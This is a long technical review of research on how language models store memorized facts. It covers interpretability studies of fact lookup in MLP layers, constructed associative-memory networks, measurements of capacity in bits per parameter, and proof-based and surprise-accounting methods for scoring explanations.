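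Suppose a second neuron outputs −1 on James and −4 on Judge, and that a positive sum means basketball and a negative sum means baseball. The first neuron's output is positive for both men and the second's is negative for both, so neither sign alone distinguishes them. The sum is 2 for James and −3 for Judge, which gives the correct sport for each. The sums would be the same if the first neuron had output 5 and 0 and the second −3 and −3. Training only has to find outputs whose sums have the correct sign for every athlete, so there need not be any further reason why a given neuron outputs 3 rather than 5.

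For Pythia, a complete list of this sort would have 75 million entries, one for each pairing of 50,000 neurons with 1,500 athletes. The table of athletes and sports holds at most about 2,400 bits, so the neuron-by-neuron description is far longer, yet it lets us predict no additional answers. The study also had far fewer athletes than neurons, so its data could not determine what each neuron does, and the five layers surely store many other facts.

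Weighted sums of microfeatures can describe any network on a finite list of inputs, even a network that generalizes well. For example, a neuron in an image model might activate strongly on a certain list of pictures, but the description "has a vertical edge on the left" could replace that list. The description is shorter and also predicts the neuron's activation on new pictures. The argument therefore depends on the fourth step, that no such replacement exists for pure lookup.

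To study pure memorization, the team also trained networks with one or two MLP layers to map pairs of integers to random labels. They had all the data and knew it contained no pattern, but these networks were no easier to interpret than Pythia.

### What the argument leaves open

The argument counts only macrofeatures as meaningful, so its conclusion is narrower than it may seem. A neuron that responds only to Michael Jordan would represent a microfeature, but most people would say they understood it. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a similar example built by hand, an MLP layer that reserves three neurons for each pair of a subject and an answer and makes no mistakes. A few sentences and a table would explain that layer completely.

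The argument rules out an explanation that makes the table unnecessary, but not an explanation of how a network organizes its storage. The team also doubts that trained networks have an organization worth describing, but for more practical reasons. Using one neuron per athlete would waste neurons, and there are probably many dense, messy ways to fit the facts, with nothing in training to favor a tidy one.

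Google DeepMind proposes one such organization. A network that memorizes might resemble bagging, a statistical technique that combines many weak classifiers. Each neuron would be slightly better than chance at telling the sports apart, and because the neurons' errors would be largely independent, their sum would be accurate. That would explain why many neurons matter a little and few matter much. But the team knows no efficient way to search for hypotheses like this. Whenever it refuted one, similar hypotheses remained possible and were usually harder to test. It also doubts that knowing the network resembles bagging would be of much use.

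It also mentions the option of asking why a network gives an answer, rather than how, by using influence functions to trace the answer to training examples.

A language model might memorize an arbitrary fact by connecting it to something it already knows, as people often do. A commenter on the posts raised this possibility, which bears on the fourth step. Someone learning base64, a code for writing data as text, might remember that "VA==" stands for "T" because the two together suggest VAT, value added tax. If a model did something similar, the path from a name to a sport could pass through meaningful intermediate values even though no rule connects the two. Nobody has shown that Pythia does this, but the possibility means that a network's solution can have structure even when the task offers no generalization.

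Canary strings are random sequences that people put in documents to detect later whether a model trained on them, and some language models can reproduce them. A random string has no origin, topic or category to exploit, so it may be the best real example of what the argument describes.

Athletes' sports are not a pure case of memorization, because a name can hint at the sport. Its last token alone allows a better guess than chance. To the extent that Pythia uses such clues, there are relevant macrofeatures, and the usual search for a circuit makes sense. But these clues cannot account for most of the model's accuracy, and the argument applies to the rest.

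Facts can also be related to each other without being predictable from the name. Google DeepMind gives the example of points that have both a color and a shape. Nothing else about a point predicts its color or shape, but blue points are nearly always circles, so memorizing the two together takes less storage than memorizing each separately. Facts about real athletes are related in the same way, since anyone who plays for the Chicago Bulls plays basketball. A network could look up an athlete's team and infer the sport from it, so "plays for the Bulls" would be a meaningful intermediate value.

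The researchers exclude features of this kind because they become available only after a lookup, which is reasonable if each athlete has only one fact. With nine facts about Michael Jordan, the boundary between looking up a fact and working it out is less clear. Still, if Pythia derived the sport from the athlete's team in a simple way, the neurons that matter for the Bulls should also matter for basketball, and the near-zero correlations are evidence against that.

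In the end the team recommended treating the five layers as a black box. Interpretability researchers already accept that a model's token embeddings come from a big table, and they don't try to explain how it produces them. They could likewise treat the early MLP layers as a table for names that span several tokens, and study what its entries represent and how later layers use them.

This puts the facts outside the explanation of how the network works. The team concedes in a note that, without understanding the mechanism, it may be hard to verify that one has found every fact these layers add. They suggest checking how much of the loss on representative text the known facts account for. The test is sensible, but running it requires a list of the facts, which is the table that the black box was meant to hide.

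The project took six or seven months of full-time work. One of the researchers later called the results fairly negative and said they had been a useful reason to move away from ambitious interpretability. The researcher also noted that little later research had built on the study. A commenter on the posts was more hopeful, suggesting that dangerous abilities might not depend much on uninterpretable memorization, in which case recognizing the circuits that use facts could be enough.

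### Neurons for particular people and things

Later researchers have found more order in single neurons than the DeepMind team did. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) searched Qwen2.5-7B for MLP neurons that respond consistently to one person, place or thing across different prompts. Suppressing these neurons made the model lose facts about their particular subjects, and activating just one often made it recall them. The paper calls them entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron in the brain that responds to just one person. Entity cells are common but not universal, and the clearest examples are for popular subjects.

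This result is hard to reconcile with the nine facts about Michael Jordan in Pythia, which seemed to depend on different neurons. Both results could be right, because the models differ and a search for the most consistent neurons tends to find the cases where the pattern is clearest.

If entity cells were the rule, an explanation could do much better than a black box. Beckmann describes an idealized version of recall in which weights connect a "Michael Jordan" feature to features for his attributes. Someone could then read the facts from those weights without running the model on each name. The result would still be a table, but it would show where in the network each entry is. Superposition may be an obstacle, because it would spread the Michael Jordan feature over many neurons. The evidence from Qwen is also weakest for obscure people, who make up most of any long list.

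Shone and Dunlap (2026) reply most directly to the DeepMind study in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output, whereas much earlier work had looked at what makes it activate. They confirm that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed across neurons and still readable.

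Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a version of Llama-3.1-8B that adds "John" to the output both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the model names the writer of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output has an obvious meaning, which the DeepMind team couldn't find for most neurons in Pythia. But that meaning doesn't explain why the model connects the fourth Gospel with John rather than Luke. Explaining that requires looking at what activates the neuron, which is the arbitrary part of the fact.

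Goodfire, an interpretability company, has made the boldest claims. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. The essay calls the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation its "poles". It estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

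Its examples include a neuron for Donald Trump, which also responds weakly to MAGA hats, and one for the Titanic, which responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. These resemble entity cells and give some support to the idea that networks give well-known subjects their own neurons. But a label like "Titanic" does not include the year the ship sank or the number of people on board, so explaining low loss on questions about the ship would also require the facts connected to the neuron.

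Cammarata also reports that neurons in image networks with less room cover broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things. That seems a poor option for arbitrary facts, because a neuron that detects athletes in general can't distinguish the ones who play baseball. A network short of room would have to store fewer athletes or let their entries overlap. Another of the essay's observations fits memorization better. A neuron that began by detecting "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", much like the mnemonic that the commenter on the DeepMind posts had in mind.

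Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports measurements from a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run raised the loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons could also be used to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would activate in a given passage or in random text. However, average loss can hide missing facts. If a network stores an obscure athlete's sport in many small contributions, removing weak activations could erase that fact and barely change the average loss.

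How far the results extend to other models is disputed. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons on each token, but a smaller share of their total. Between the smallest and largest models in Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. An explanation of a single prediction might therefore need more parts as models grow, even if each part is easy to describe.

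*Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, cites two skeptics of the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

None of this work appears to have achieved the DeepMind team's goal of deriving from the weights of the MLP layers which sport each name leads to. It does, however, weaken the team's guess that the neurons involved have no readable meaning.

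The two largest company teams in the field have changed their aims. In December 2025, the DeepMind team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from complete reverse-engineering, which it considered still far off, to problems where partial understanding can make AI safer. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, from fully understanding a network's mechanisms to research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

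## How many facts a network can hold

The Google DeepMind team could not work out how a trained network looks up an athlete's sport. Other researchers have built small networks that store facts by design, so they know why every weight has its value. These networks show how much a complete account of the storage mechanism improves an explanation. Several groups have also measured how many bits trained networks hold, which gives a rough idea of how long a list of the facts in them would be.

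### Storing facts in a single matrix

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, start from the same kind of key-value matrix that rank-one editing assumes. If question x has the vector eₓ and its right answer has the vector u_f(x), all of length 1, the memory is

W = Σₓ u_f(x) eₓᵀ.

To answer a question, one multiplies W by eₓ and picks the answer whose vector has the largest dot product with the result. The result only has to have a larger dot product with the right answer's vector than with any other, even if it doesn't equal that vector. This tolerance lets the matrix hold more facts than it has dimensions.

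A two-dimensional memory shows how facts interfere. Let Michael Jordan's key be (1, 0) and Aaron Judge's (0.6, 0.8), and let basketball be (1, 0) and baseball (0, 1). The formula gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying it by Jordan's key gives (1, 0.6), a score of 1 for basketball and 0.6 for baseball. The 0.6 is interference from Judge's entry, which occurs because the two keys overlap. Basketball still has the higher score, so Jordan's answer is correct. Judge's key gives (0.6, 1), which correctly favors baseball.

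Now we add a second baseball player, Babe Ruth, with the key (0.6, −0.8). The rows become (1, 0) and (1.2, 0). Jordan's key then gives (1, 1.2), because each baseball player contributes 0.6 to the score for baseball. The memory therefore returns baseball for Jordan, although his entry has not changed.

Interference is much weaker with random vectors in many dimensions. Two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√d. A wrong answer's score has one term for each stored fact, and each term is the product of two such dot products, so its size is about 1/d. Because the terms have random signs, N of them add up to roughly √N/d, while the right answer scores 1 before interference. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 facts, the typical interference is only 0.1. If the keys had to be perpendicular, the same matrix could store only 1,000 facts.

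The number of facts can therefore grow in proportion to d², the number of weights in the matrix, up to logarithmic factors. Nichani and colleagues prove this assuming that no two questions have the same answer. Otherwise, interference can build up as it did for Jordan, and the capacity may be as low as d. They also note that a single step of gradient descent on a simple objective produces this matrix, so training could plausibly produce something like it.

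An MLP can reduce the interference further. In the version that Nichani and colleagues analyze, each stored fact contributes in proportion to a power of the overlap between its key and the question's key, rather than the overlap itself. Raising to a power shrinks partial overlaps and leaves an overlap of 1 unchanged. In the example, squaring would turn 0.6 into 0.36 and lower Jordan's score for baseball from 1.2 to 0.72, so basketball would again score highest.

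Nichani and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers on random facts. The number of facts the models could learn grew in proportion to their total number of weights, and extra attention weights could make up for a shortage of MLP weights. *Physics of Language Models* likewise found that, after enough training, models without any MLP layers came close to the usual capacity. These results make it less surprising that models differ in which layers they use for recall.

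### Building an MLP from a list of facts

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, calculate that the guarantee for the MLP memory allows for log¹¹ V times more weights than the theoretical minimum, where V is the number of possible answers. They designed an MLP that closes this gap when the answer vectors are well spread. Their method calculates the weights from a list of keys, a list of values and a table that matches them.

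An obvious design would output the whole value vector for each key, which takes about d weights per fact. That is wasteful, because the output only has to pick out one of V values. Dugan and colleagues instead give each value a short code of m numbers. An encoder turns a key into the code for its value, and a decoder expands the code into a vector with d dimensions. The weights come from these steps:

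1. For each value, find the output direction that best separates it from all the others. This is often not the value's own vector. If one value vector is twice as long as another and points the same way, outputting the shorter one gives the longer one the higher score.
2. Draw a random matrix D with d rows and m columns. The code for a value is Dᵀ times its output direction, and the decoder multiplies the code by D. Random projections roughly preserve angles (a result called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma), so the right value still scores highest with good probability if m is a modest multiple of log V.
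3. For each of the m numbers in the code, build a small gated MLP, which multiplies two functions of its input. Its output is the sum of the entries of σ(Gx) ⊙ Ax, where G and A are weight matrices, σ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Draw G at random. The gates σ(Gx) are then known numbers for every key, so the output depends linearly on A, and each fact gives one linear equation in A's entries.
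4. Solve these equations for A. For almost any set of keys, a solution exists as long as A has at least as many entries as there are facts. Then stack the m small MLPs and attach the decoder.

In a simple special case, the table can be read directly from the weights. Suppose each key stands for an ordered pair of items i and j, with 1 in position i, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. With gates chosen to let through only position i, the entry in row i and column j of A is the desired output with its sign reversed.

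With general keys, every entry of A can depend on every fact, because the entries come from solving all the equations together. The neurons might be as hard to interpret individually as those in Pythia. The builders can still explain every weight, but their explanation refers to the whole list of facts.

Each small MLP needs about two weights per fact, so the encoder needs about 2m weights per fact. Since m grows like log V, storing F facts with F possible answers takes on the order of F log F weights. Going from a thousand facts to a million takes about 2,000 times as many weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, no method that works for every table can make the number of weights grow more slowly. The exact number also depends on how tightly the value vectors crowd together. Dugan and colleagues' measure of this crowding predicts the necessary size of both built and trained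 MLPs with an R² above 0.97.

In experiments, MLPs built by the new method needed 5 to 150 times fewer weights than those of Nichani and colleagues. MLPs trained by gradient descent needed about 20 times fewer than the new method. Training its encoder and decoder, instead of calculating them, narrowed this gap to about 4 times. The number of weights needed grows with the number of facts at the same rate for the new method and for gradient descent.

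Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, return to associative memory and build an MLP that approximately squares the overlap between keys, as in the Jordan example. With F facts, d dimensions and m hidden neurons, they show that the right answer leads every wrong one by at least

1 − C √(F log F / (md)),

where C is a constant. The 1 is the signal from the fact itself and the rest is interference from the others. The lead stays positive if md, which is proportional to the number of weights, grows like F log F.

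Garcia and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, one can rewrite any MLP exactly as an associative memory over a list of example inputs. The values stored in this memory are the MLP's own outputs, so the rewriting is not a general explanation of MLPs. It works even for an MLP that has learned a rule, so it has the same weakness as describing a neuron by its activation on each athlete.

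These MLPs also work inside a small transformer. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, a post from the Stanford group, lists the changes this required, such as removing the residual connections so that information could not bypass the MLP. The researchers could then swap a trained MLP for another that held different facts, and the transformer gave the new answers without further training, though its loss on other tokens rose by about 3%. In Garcia and colleagues' version, which changed the author for 10% of a set of books, swapping scored 0.999 on a test of editing, compared with 0.550 for the best existing method.

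None of this establishes that large language models store facts in the same way. Garcia and colleagues say their analysis covers only MLPs they built, in a one-layer transformer. The shared growth rate suggests that large language models might store facts this way, but quite different mechanisms could have the same rate.

### Capacity in bits per parameter

The number of weights alone doesn't measure capacity, because a weight with enough decimal places can hold any amount of information. Nichani and colleagues mention networks that memorize N labels with about √N weights, but each weight then needs about √N bits, so the total is still about N bits. The number of weights in Garcia and colleagues' MLP grows at the minimum rate, but the number of bits has an extra logarithmic factor.

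*Physics of Language Models* made an early measurement in bits, using up to 20 million invented people. Each had a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The number of options for each attribute implies about 47 bits per person, apart from the name and pronoun. (The biographies also gave the city where each person worked, but this followed from the employer, so it added nothing per person.)

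Models based on GPT-2 stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. At that rate, the 47 bits of facts about one person use the capacity of about 23 parameters. With 100 exposures per fact, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, models stored 20 times less of the useful knowledge after 100 exposures. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced this loss to a factor of two. A model's size therefore limits how many facts it can store, but the number it does store also depends on the rest of its training text.

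A model can lower its loss on biographies by learning their grammar and phrasing or by learning their facts. Morris and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using random strings, which a model can predict only by memorizing them. For example, a string of 64 tokens chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model gives the string a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, encoding it using the model takes 100 bits, so the weights must store the other 604.

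Adding up these savings over all the strings gives the total the model has memorized. As the researchers trained on larger sets of strings, this total rose and then leveled off, and they took the plateau as the model's capacity. For GPT-style models, it was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The version at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, *How much can language models memorize?*, covers hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. On ordinary text, those models memorized particular passages until they reached capacity, then memorized less as they began to generalize.

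Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement with strings of exactly 704 bits. A model with 2.2 million parameters stored 3.95 bits per parameter. To check the measurement, they scored strings the model had not seen and found less than 0.25 bits of apparent memorization in each. Training time mattered here too. The same model had stored only 3.04 bits per parameter after a sixteenth of the training. They also trained adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Adapters on MLP layers stored about 1.5 times as much as adapters of the same size on attention layers.

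The number of bits a network can store per parameter varies. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on random labels and measured only 0.785 bits per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports that, over the range it tested, the smallest width that allows perfect memorization grows only logarithmically with dataset size. This could not continue indefinitely if only the width grew, because the weights would eventually have fewer bits than the data.

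The number of exposures a model needs to memorize a sequence also varies. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) finds that larger models memorize a random sequence after fewer presentations, and that practice on random sequences makes new ones quicker to memorize, even though the sequences have nothing in common.

Measurements on real facts are less direct but give similar results. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote a test of 1,400 questions whose answers are hard to derive, such as the year an institution was founded. Someone who can narrow the answer to 500 possible years still needs about 9 bits to identify the right one. Among 93 open models, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Newer models did no measurably better than older ones of the same size. By contrast, Li cites an estimate that general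 capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. Better training can apparently fit a skill into fewer weights, but it has done little to reduce the number needed to store arbitrary facts.

### The minimum size of an explanation

A short recipe and a long table of facts explain each of Dugan and colleagues' MLPs. The recipe is about a page of algebra plus a way to generate the random matrices, and it is the same for ten facts or ten million. It takes the table as input. Together, the recipe and the table reproduce every weight, so they fully explain how the MLP stores its facts.

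Understanding the recipe doesn't shorten the table. Nichani and colleagues prove a lower bound for a situation in which N questions each have an answer drawn at random from M possibilities. Someone sees all the answers, writes down B bits, and later has to predict the answers from those bits alone. If p(x) is how often question x comes up, and the questions run from most to least common, the expected loss is at least

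log₂ M × (the sum of p(x) over x ≥ B / log₂ M).

B bits are enough for about B / log₂ M answers, and each remaining question adds log₂ M bits of loss whenever it comes up. Zero loss therefore requires at least N log₂ M bits. Nichani and colleagues are describing a network, but the proof works for any B bits, including a written explanation, so a reader who has only the explanation faces the same limit.

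A thousand birthdays contain about 8,500 bits. If questions about them are equally common, an explanation that can hold only half of those bits has an average loss of at least about 4.25 bits per question, even if it describes the encoder and decoder perfectly. The minimum loss is lower if some questions are much more common than others, because the explanation can include the answers to those first. If a question's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, doubling the explanation's length roughly halves the minimum loss.

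The bound applies to facts, so an explanation can still be shorter than the network. If a network with 16-bit weights has memorized as much as it can, at 3.6 bits per parameter, a list of everything it has memorized would take less than a quarter of the space its weights do. If the measured rate holds for a model with 8 billion parameters, the list would be about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, which people could search but is too long for them to read.

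To predict a network's loss from an explanation alone, the explanation must include the facts the network stores as well as how it stores them. In one experiment by Nichani and colleagues, a small transformer learned facts about 16 subjects and 4 relations, with 8 possible answers for each relation. Its loss started at 5 bits, which is the loss from guessing at random among all 32 answers, then stayed near 3 bits for a while before falling to zero. On the plateau, the model had learned which answers suit each relation but ignored the subject, like someone who names a random capital when asked for the capital of France. A reader who knows the storage scheme and the possible answers, but none of the facts, can't get below 3 bits per question either. Specifying the answers to all 64 questions, at 3 bits each, takes 192 bits.

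Dugan and colleagues prove that their recipe for building an MLP works for every table of facts. Someone who knows that the builders used the same table as the test can therefore predict, without seeing any entries, that the MLP will get every answer right. This prediction depends on the stored facts matching the test, which isn't guaranteed for a trained network. Checking for a match means comparing the network's answers with the data.

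## Small algorithmic models explained by proofs and by counting bits

Finding the largest of four numbers requires no arbitrary facts, so a small model that has learned to do it can show what a good explanation looks like when nothing has to be memorized. Researchers have explained such models with proofs and estimates, and proposed a way to score explanations in bits. For memorized facts, this score makes it fairly clear when a lookup table is a good enough explanation.

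### Proving that a model finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one attention head, no MLP layers and 8,320 weights. Training used less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible sequences, but on average the models get 99.92% of all sequences right. A plain table of the answers, at 6 bits each, would take about 100 million bits, far more than the weights can hold, so the models must have learned a rule.

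The rule is simple. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in size. If the two largest numbers are 39 and 40, for example, 40 gets 3.4 times as much attention as 39. The head then copies what it attends to into the output, so the largest number gets the highest score. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path from embedding to unembedding. (Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but one of these is the largest in only about 0.01% of sequences.)

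Gross and colleagues used this description to prove lower bounds on models' accuracy. Each proof has two parts. The first is a general mathematical argument that a certain calculation on a model's weights never gives a number above that model's true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for one particular model. The record is by far the longer part, so the researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in it.

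Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% requires no calculation. At the other extreme, a brute-force proof runs the model on every sequence, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations and requires no understanding of the model.

The "cubic" proof uses some understanding of the model to check fewer cases. The head's output is a weighted average, so roughly speaking, a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the model further toward a wrong answer than the worst of those numbers would by itself. To show that the model is right on 10, 25, 40, 7, it is enough to check simpler sequences such as 10, 10, 40, 7 and 25, 25, 40, 7. These contain at most three different numbers, which leaves on the order of 64³ cases instead of 64⁴. The proof assumes the worst-case order of the numbers.

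"Subcubic" proofs go further and never examine three numbers together. They have to treat parts of the model separately, which can greatly lower the accuracy they guarantee. Suppose we want a lower bound on a score f(x, y) + g(y, z). Minimizing f and g separately is quick, but the two minima may use different values of y, a combination that can never occur. If g depends mostly on y, it helps to move the average of g over z into the first term, leaving only a small remainder to minimize separately. Gross and colleagues call this the "mean+diff trick", and it doubled the accuracy they could guarantee.

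The results below are averages over the 151 models. The last column is roughly how many free numbers it would still take to describe a model's behavior if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure were correct.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (%) | Free numbers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3 | 2¹⁴ |
| Subcubic | 2²¹ | 70.2 | 2¹³ |
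| Subcubic without the mean+diff trick | 2²¹ | 34.9 | 2¹³ |
| Subcubic, with attention reduced to its main component | 2²² | 67.5 | 2¹² |

Shorter proofs rely on more understanding but guarantee less, partly because that understanding is only approximately right. The subcubic proofs that treat attention as depending only on the size of a number gave better guarantees for models in which this was closer to true. A proof can therefore be used to test an interpretation as well as a model.

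Even the explanation of this simple rule contains a table of scores, because Gross and colleagues found no short description of how the model copies numbers. Their proofs instead calculate a copying score for every pairing of an input number with an output number. There are 4,096 of these scores, about as many as the free numbers left by the last proof in the table.

The savings in computation grow with the size of the task. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, a brute-force proof would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The cubic proof runs in under two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) later extended the approach to the MLP layer of a model that does modular addition.

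All of these proofs start from a given list of inputs, their frequencies and the right answers. Here one sentence is enough to specify them, because every sequence is equally likely and the right answer is always the largest number. A theorem about which sports 1,500 athletes play would be much longer, because it would have to state each athlete's sport.

The proof would also have to use every entry. A proof that never used Michael Jordan's entry would still be valid if someone changed his sport to baseball, so it couldn't guarantee that "basketball" is correct. A better understanding of the lookup might reduce the computation needed for each check, but the proof would still have to consult all 1,500 entries unless someone already knew that the weights came from the same table, as with Dugan and colleagues' MLPs.

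### Why ARC prefers estimates to proofs

ARC funded the work on compact proofs, but it considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. Its post *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must account for every way parts of the network might interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behavior in question. Each possible interaction adds an error term, and the proof must use the worst-case value for that term.

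Gross and colleagues found that reducing the model's attention scores to one main component causes only a small error. They also tried reducing each of the matrices that produce those scores, which would have taken less computation. But when they assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a network.

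ARC sees a lack of structure as hard to prove. For example, if the digits of π behave like random digits, about a tenth of them are zeros. This is a good estimate, and making it requires no deep reason, but ARC describes a proof as out of reach.

ARC's alternative is the heuristic explanation, a best estimate that assumes no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. Unlike a proof, it may have to change when someone points out more structure. Interpretability researchers already reason this way informally. If a neuron that detects curves in an image feeds into a later curve detector, they assume that no other neuron cancels its effect unless they have evidence that one does.

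Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, made such an estimate for a model that finds the largest of ten numbers. The method estimates how the attention scores and outputs are distributed, treating many of them as independent. It takes about three seconds, and for the trained model it gave 99.992%, while the true value was 99.990%. The cubic proof guarantees only 91.4% on models for the same task.

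That comparison somewhat favors the estimate, because the two numbers measure different things. Wu used the average probability that the model gives to the right answer on inputs with no repeated numbers, while the proofs count right answers on all inputs. An estimate can also exceed the true value, whereas a valid lower bound can't. When Wu added random noise to the model's weights, the estimates for 100 noisy versions exceeded the true values by about 2.5 percentage points on average.

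Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, have since proved formal guarantees for single layers of language models, though their verifier can't yet handle a whole model. They studied simpler networks trained to imitate parts of GPT-2 and four other small open models, and certified limits on how far such a network can differ from the layer it imitates when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. At one layer of GPT-2, they could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only 2 or 3 of the 20 most active features, and they think this is partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to synonyms. These guarantees cover small changes to particular sentences, so they are far from explaining a model's average loss.

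### Counting the surprise in a Boolean circuit

A proof is better if it is shorter or if its bound is tighter, but length and tightness have different units. ARC proposes scoring heuristic explanations in a single unit, bits, and calls the method surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

A good explanation has a low total of two kinds of surprise. The surprise of the explanation is the number of free choices it contains, meaning things that had to work out for no apparent reason. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the behavior still is for someone who accepts the explanation.

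ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its top half takes eight true-or-false inputs and combines them in pairs, using four gates, then two, then one. The bottom half has the same layout and uses the same inputs. A final gate combines the two halves. Many of the wires also have NOT gates, and the whole thing looks random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for every possible input. The score improves as someone notices more of its structure:

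| Patterns noticed so far | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs is equally likely to produce TRUE or FALSE. The chance that all of them produce TRUE is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, so the surprise is 256 bits.

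The final gate is an OR. Specifying this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each TRUE now has a probability of 0.75 and a surprise of log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The total surprise for 256 inputs is 106.25 bits. This explanation is far from a proof, since it would lead us to expect FALSE a quarter of the time.

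The NOT gates follow a pattern too. Each wire in the top half has a partner in the bottom half, making 15 pairs, including the two wires that enter the final gate. In the first layer, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate. In later layers, either both wires have one or neither does. The pattern consists of one yes-or-no observation per pair, so it takes 15 bits to describe.

Because of this pattern, partner wires in the first layer always carry opposite values, so their correlation is −1. They feed into partner gates, whose outputs are also opposite if one gate is an AND and the other is an OR. If both gates are the same kind, the correlation between their outputs is zero on average. Someone who hasn't looked at the gates should consider the two cases equally likely, so the expected correlation halves at each layer, from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125 at the last gate.

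The last gate outputs FALSE only if both of its inputs are FALSE. With a correlation of −0.125, the probability of this is 0.25 × (1 − 0.125), or about 0.219, so TRUE has a probability of about 0.781. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.78125), or 91.17 bits. Stating the pattern took 15 bits and saved 15.08, so by itself it's barely worth including.

It becomes useful once someone notices that the bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa. Specifying this takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, "not (a and b)" means the same as "(not a) or (not b)", so the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of them must be TRUE, so the OR of the two is always TRUE and no surprise is left. This explanation is a proof, but ARC doesn't expect the best explanation to be a proof in general. For a cryptographic hash function, ARC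 thinks we could do no better than to treat the output as random.

A search that rejected every pattern without an immediate saving might have stopped at 107.25 bits. That could be a problem for automated searches, which ARC hopes to run on real networks by using gradient descent to minimize total surprise.

No one should expect an explanation with less than 23 bits of surprise here, given how ARC built the circuit. ARC chose the gates of the top half at random, made a negated copy of that half, and joined the two with an OR. More generally, ARC suggests comparing an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior. If the two are equal, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

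### What the score depends on

Noticing the OR gate took 1 bit only because ARC considered two kinds of gate. If the gate could also have been a NAND or a NOR, which give the opposite outputs of AND and OR, picking it out of four would have taken 2 bits. All the bit counts in the example depend on the reference class, which is the set of circuits this one is compared with. In this set, each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and each wire is equally likely to have a NOT gate or not.

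Surprise accounting is hard to make precise, partly because there is no standard way to choose a reference class. If we compared the circuit only with others whose bottom half negates the top half, most of the 23 bits would disappear, but we would have learned nothing more about the circuit. The information would have moved into the choice of reference class, just as inventing a language with a one-word name for a list of birthdays moves the list into the language.

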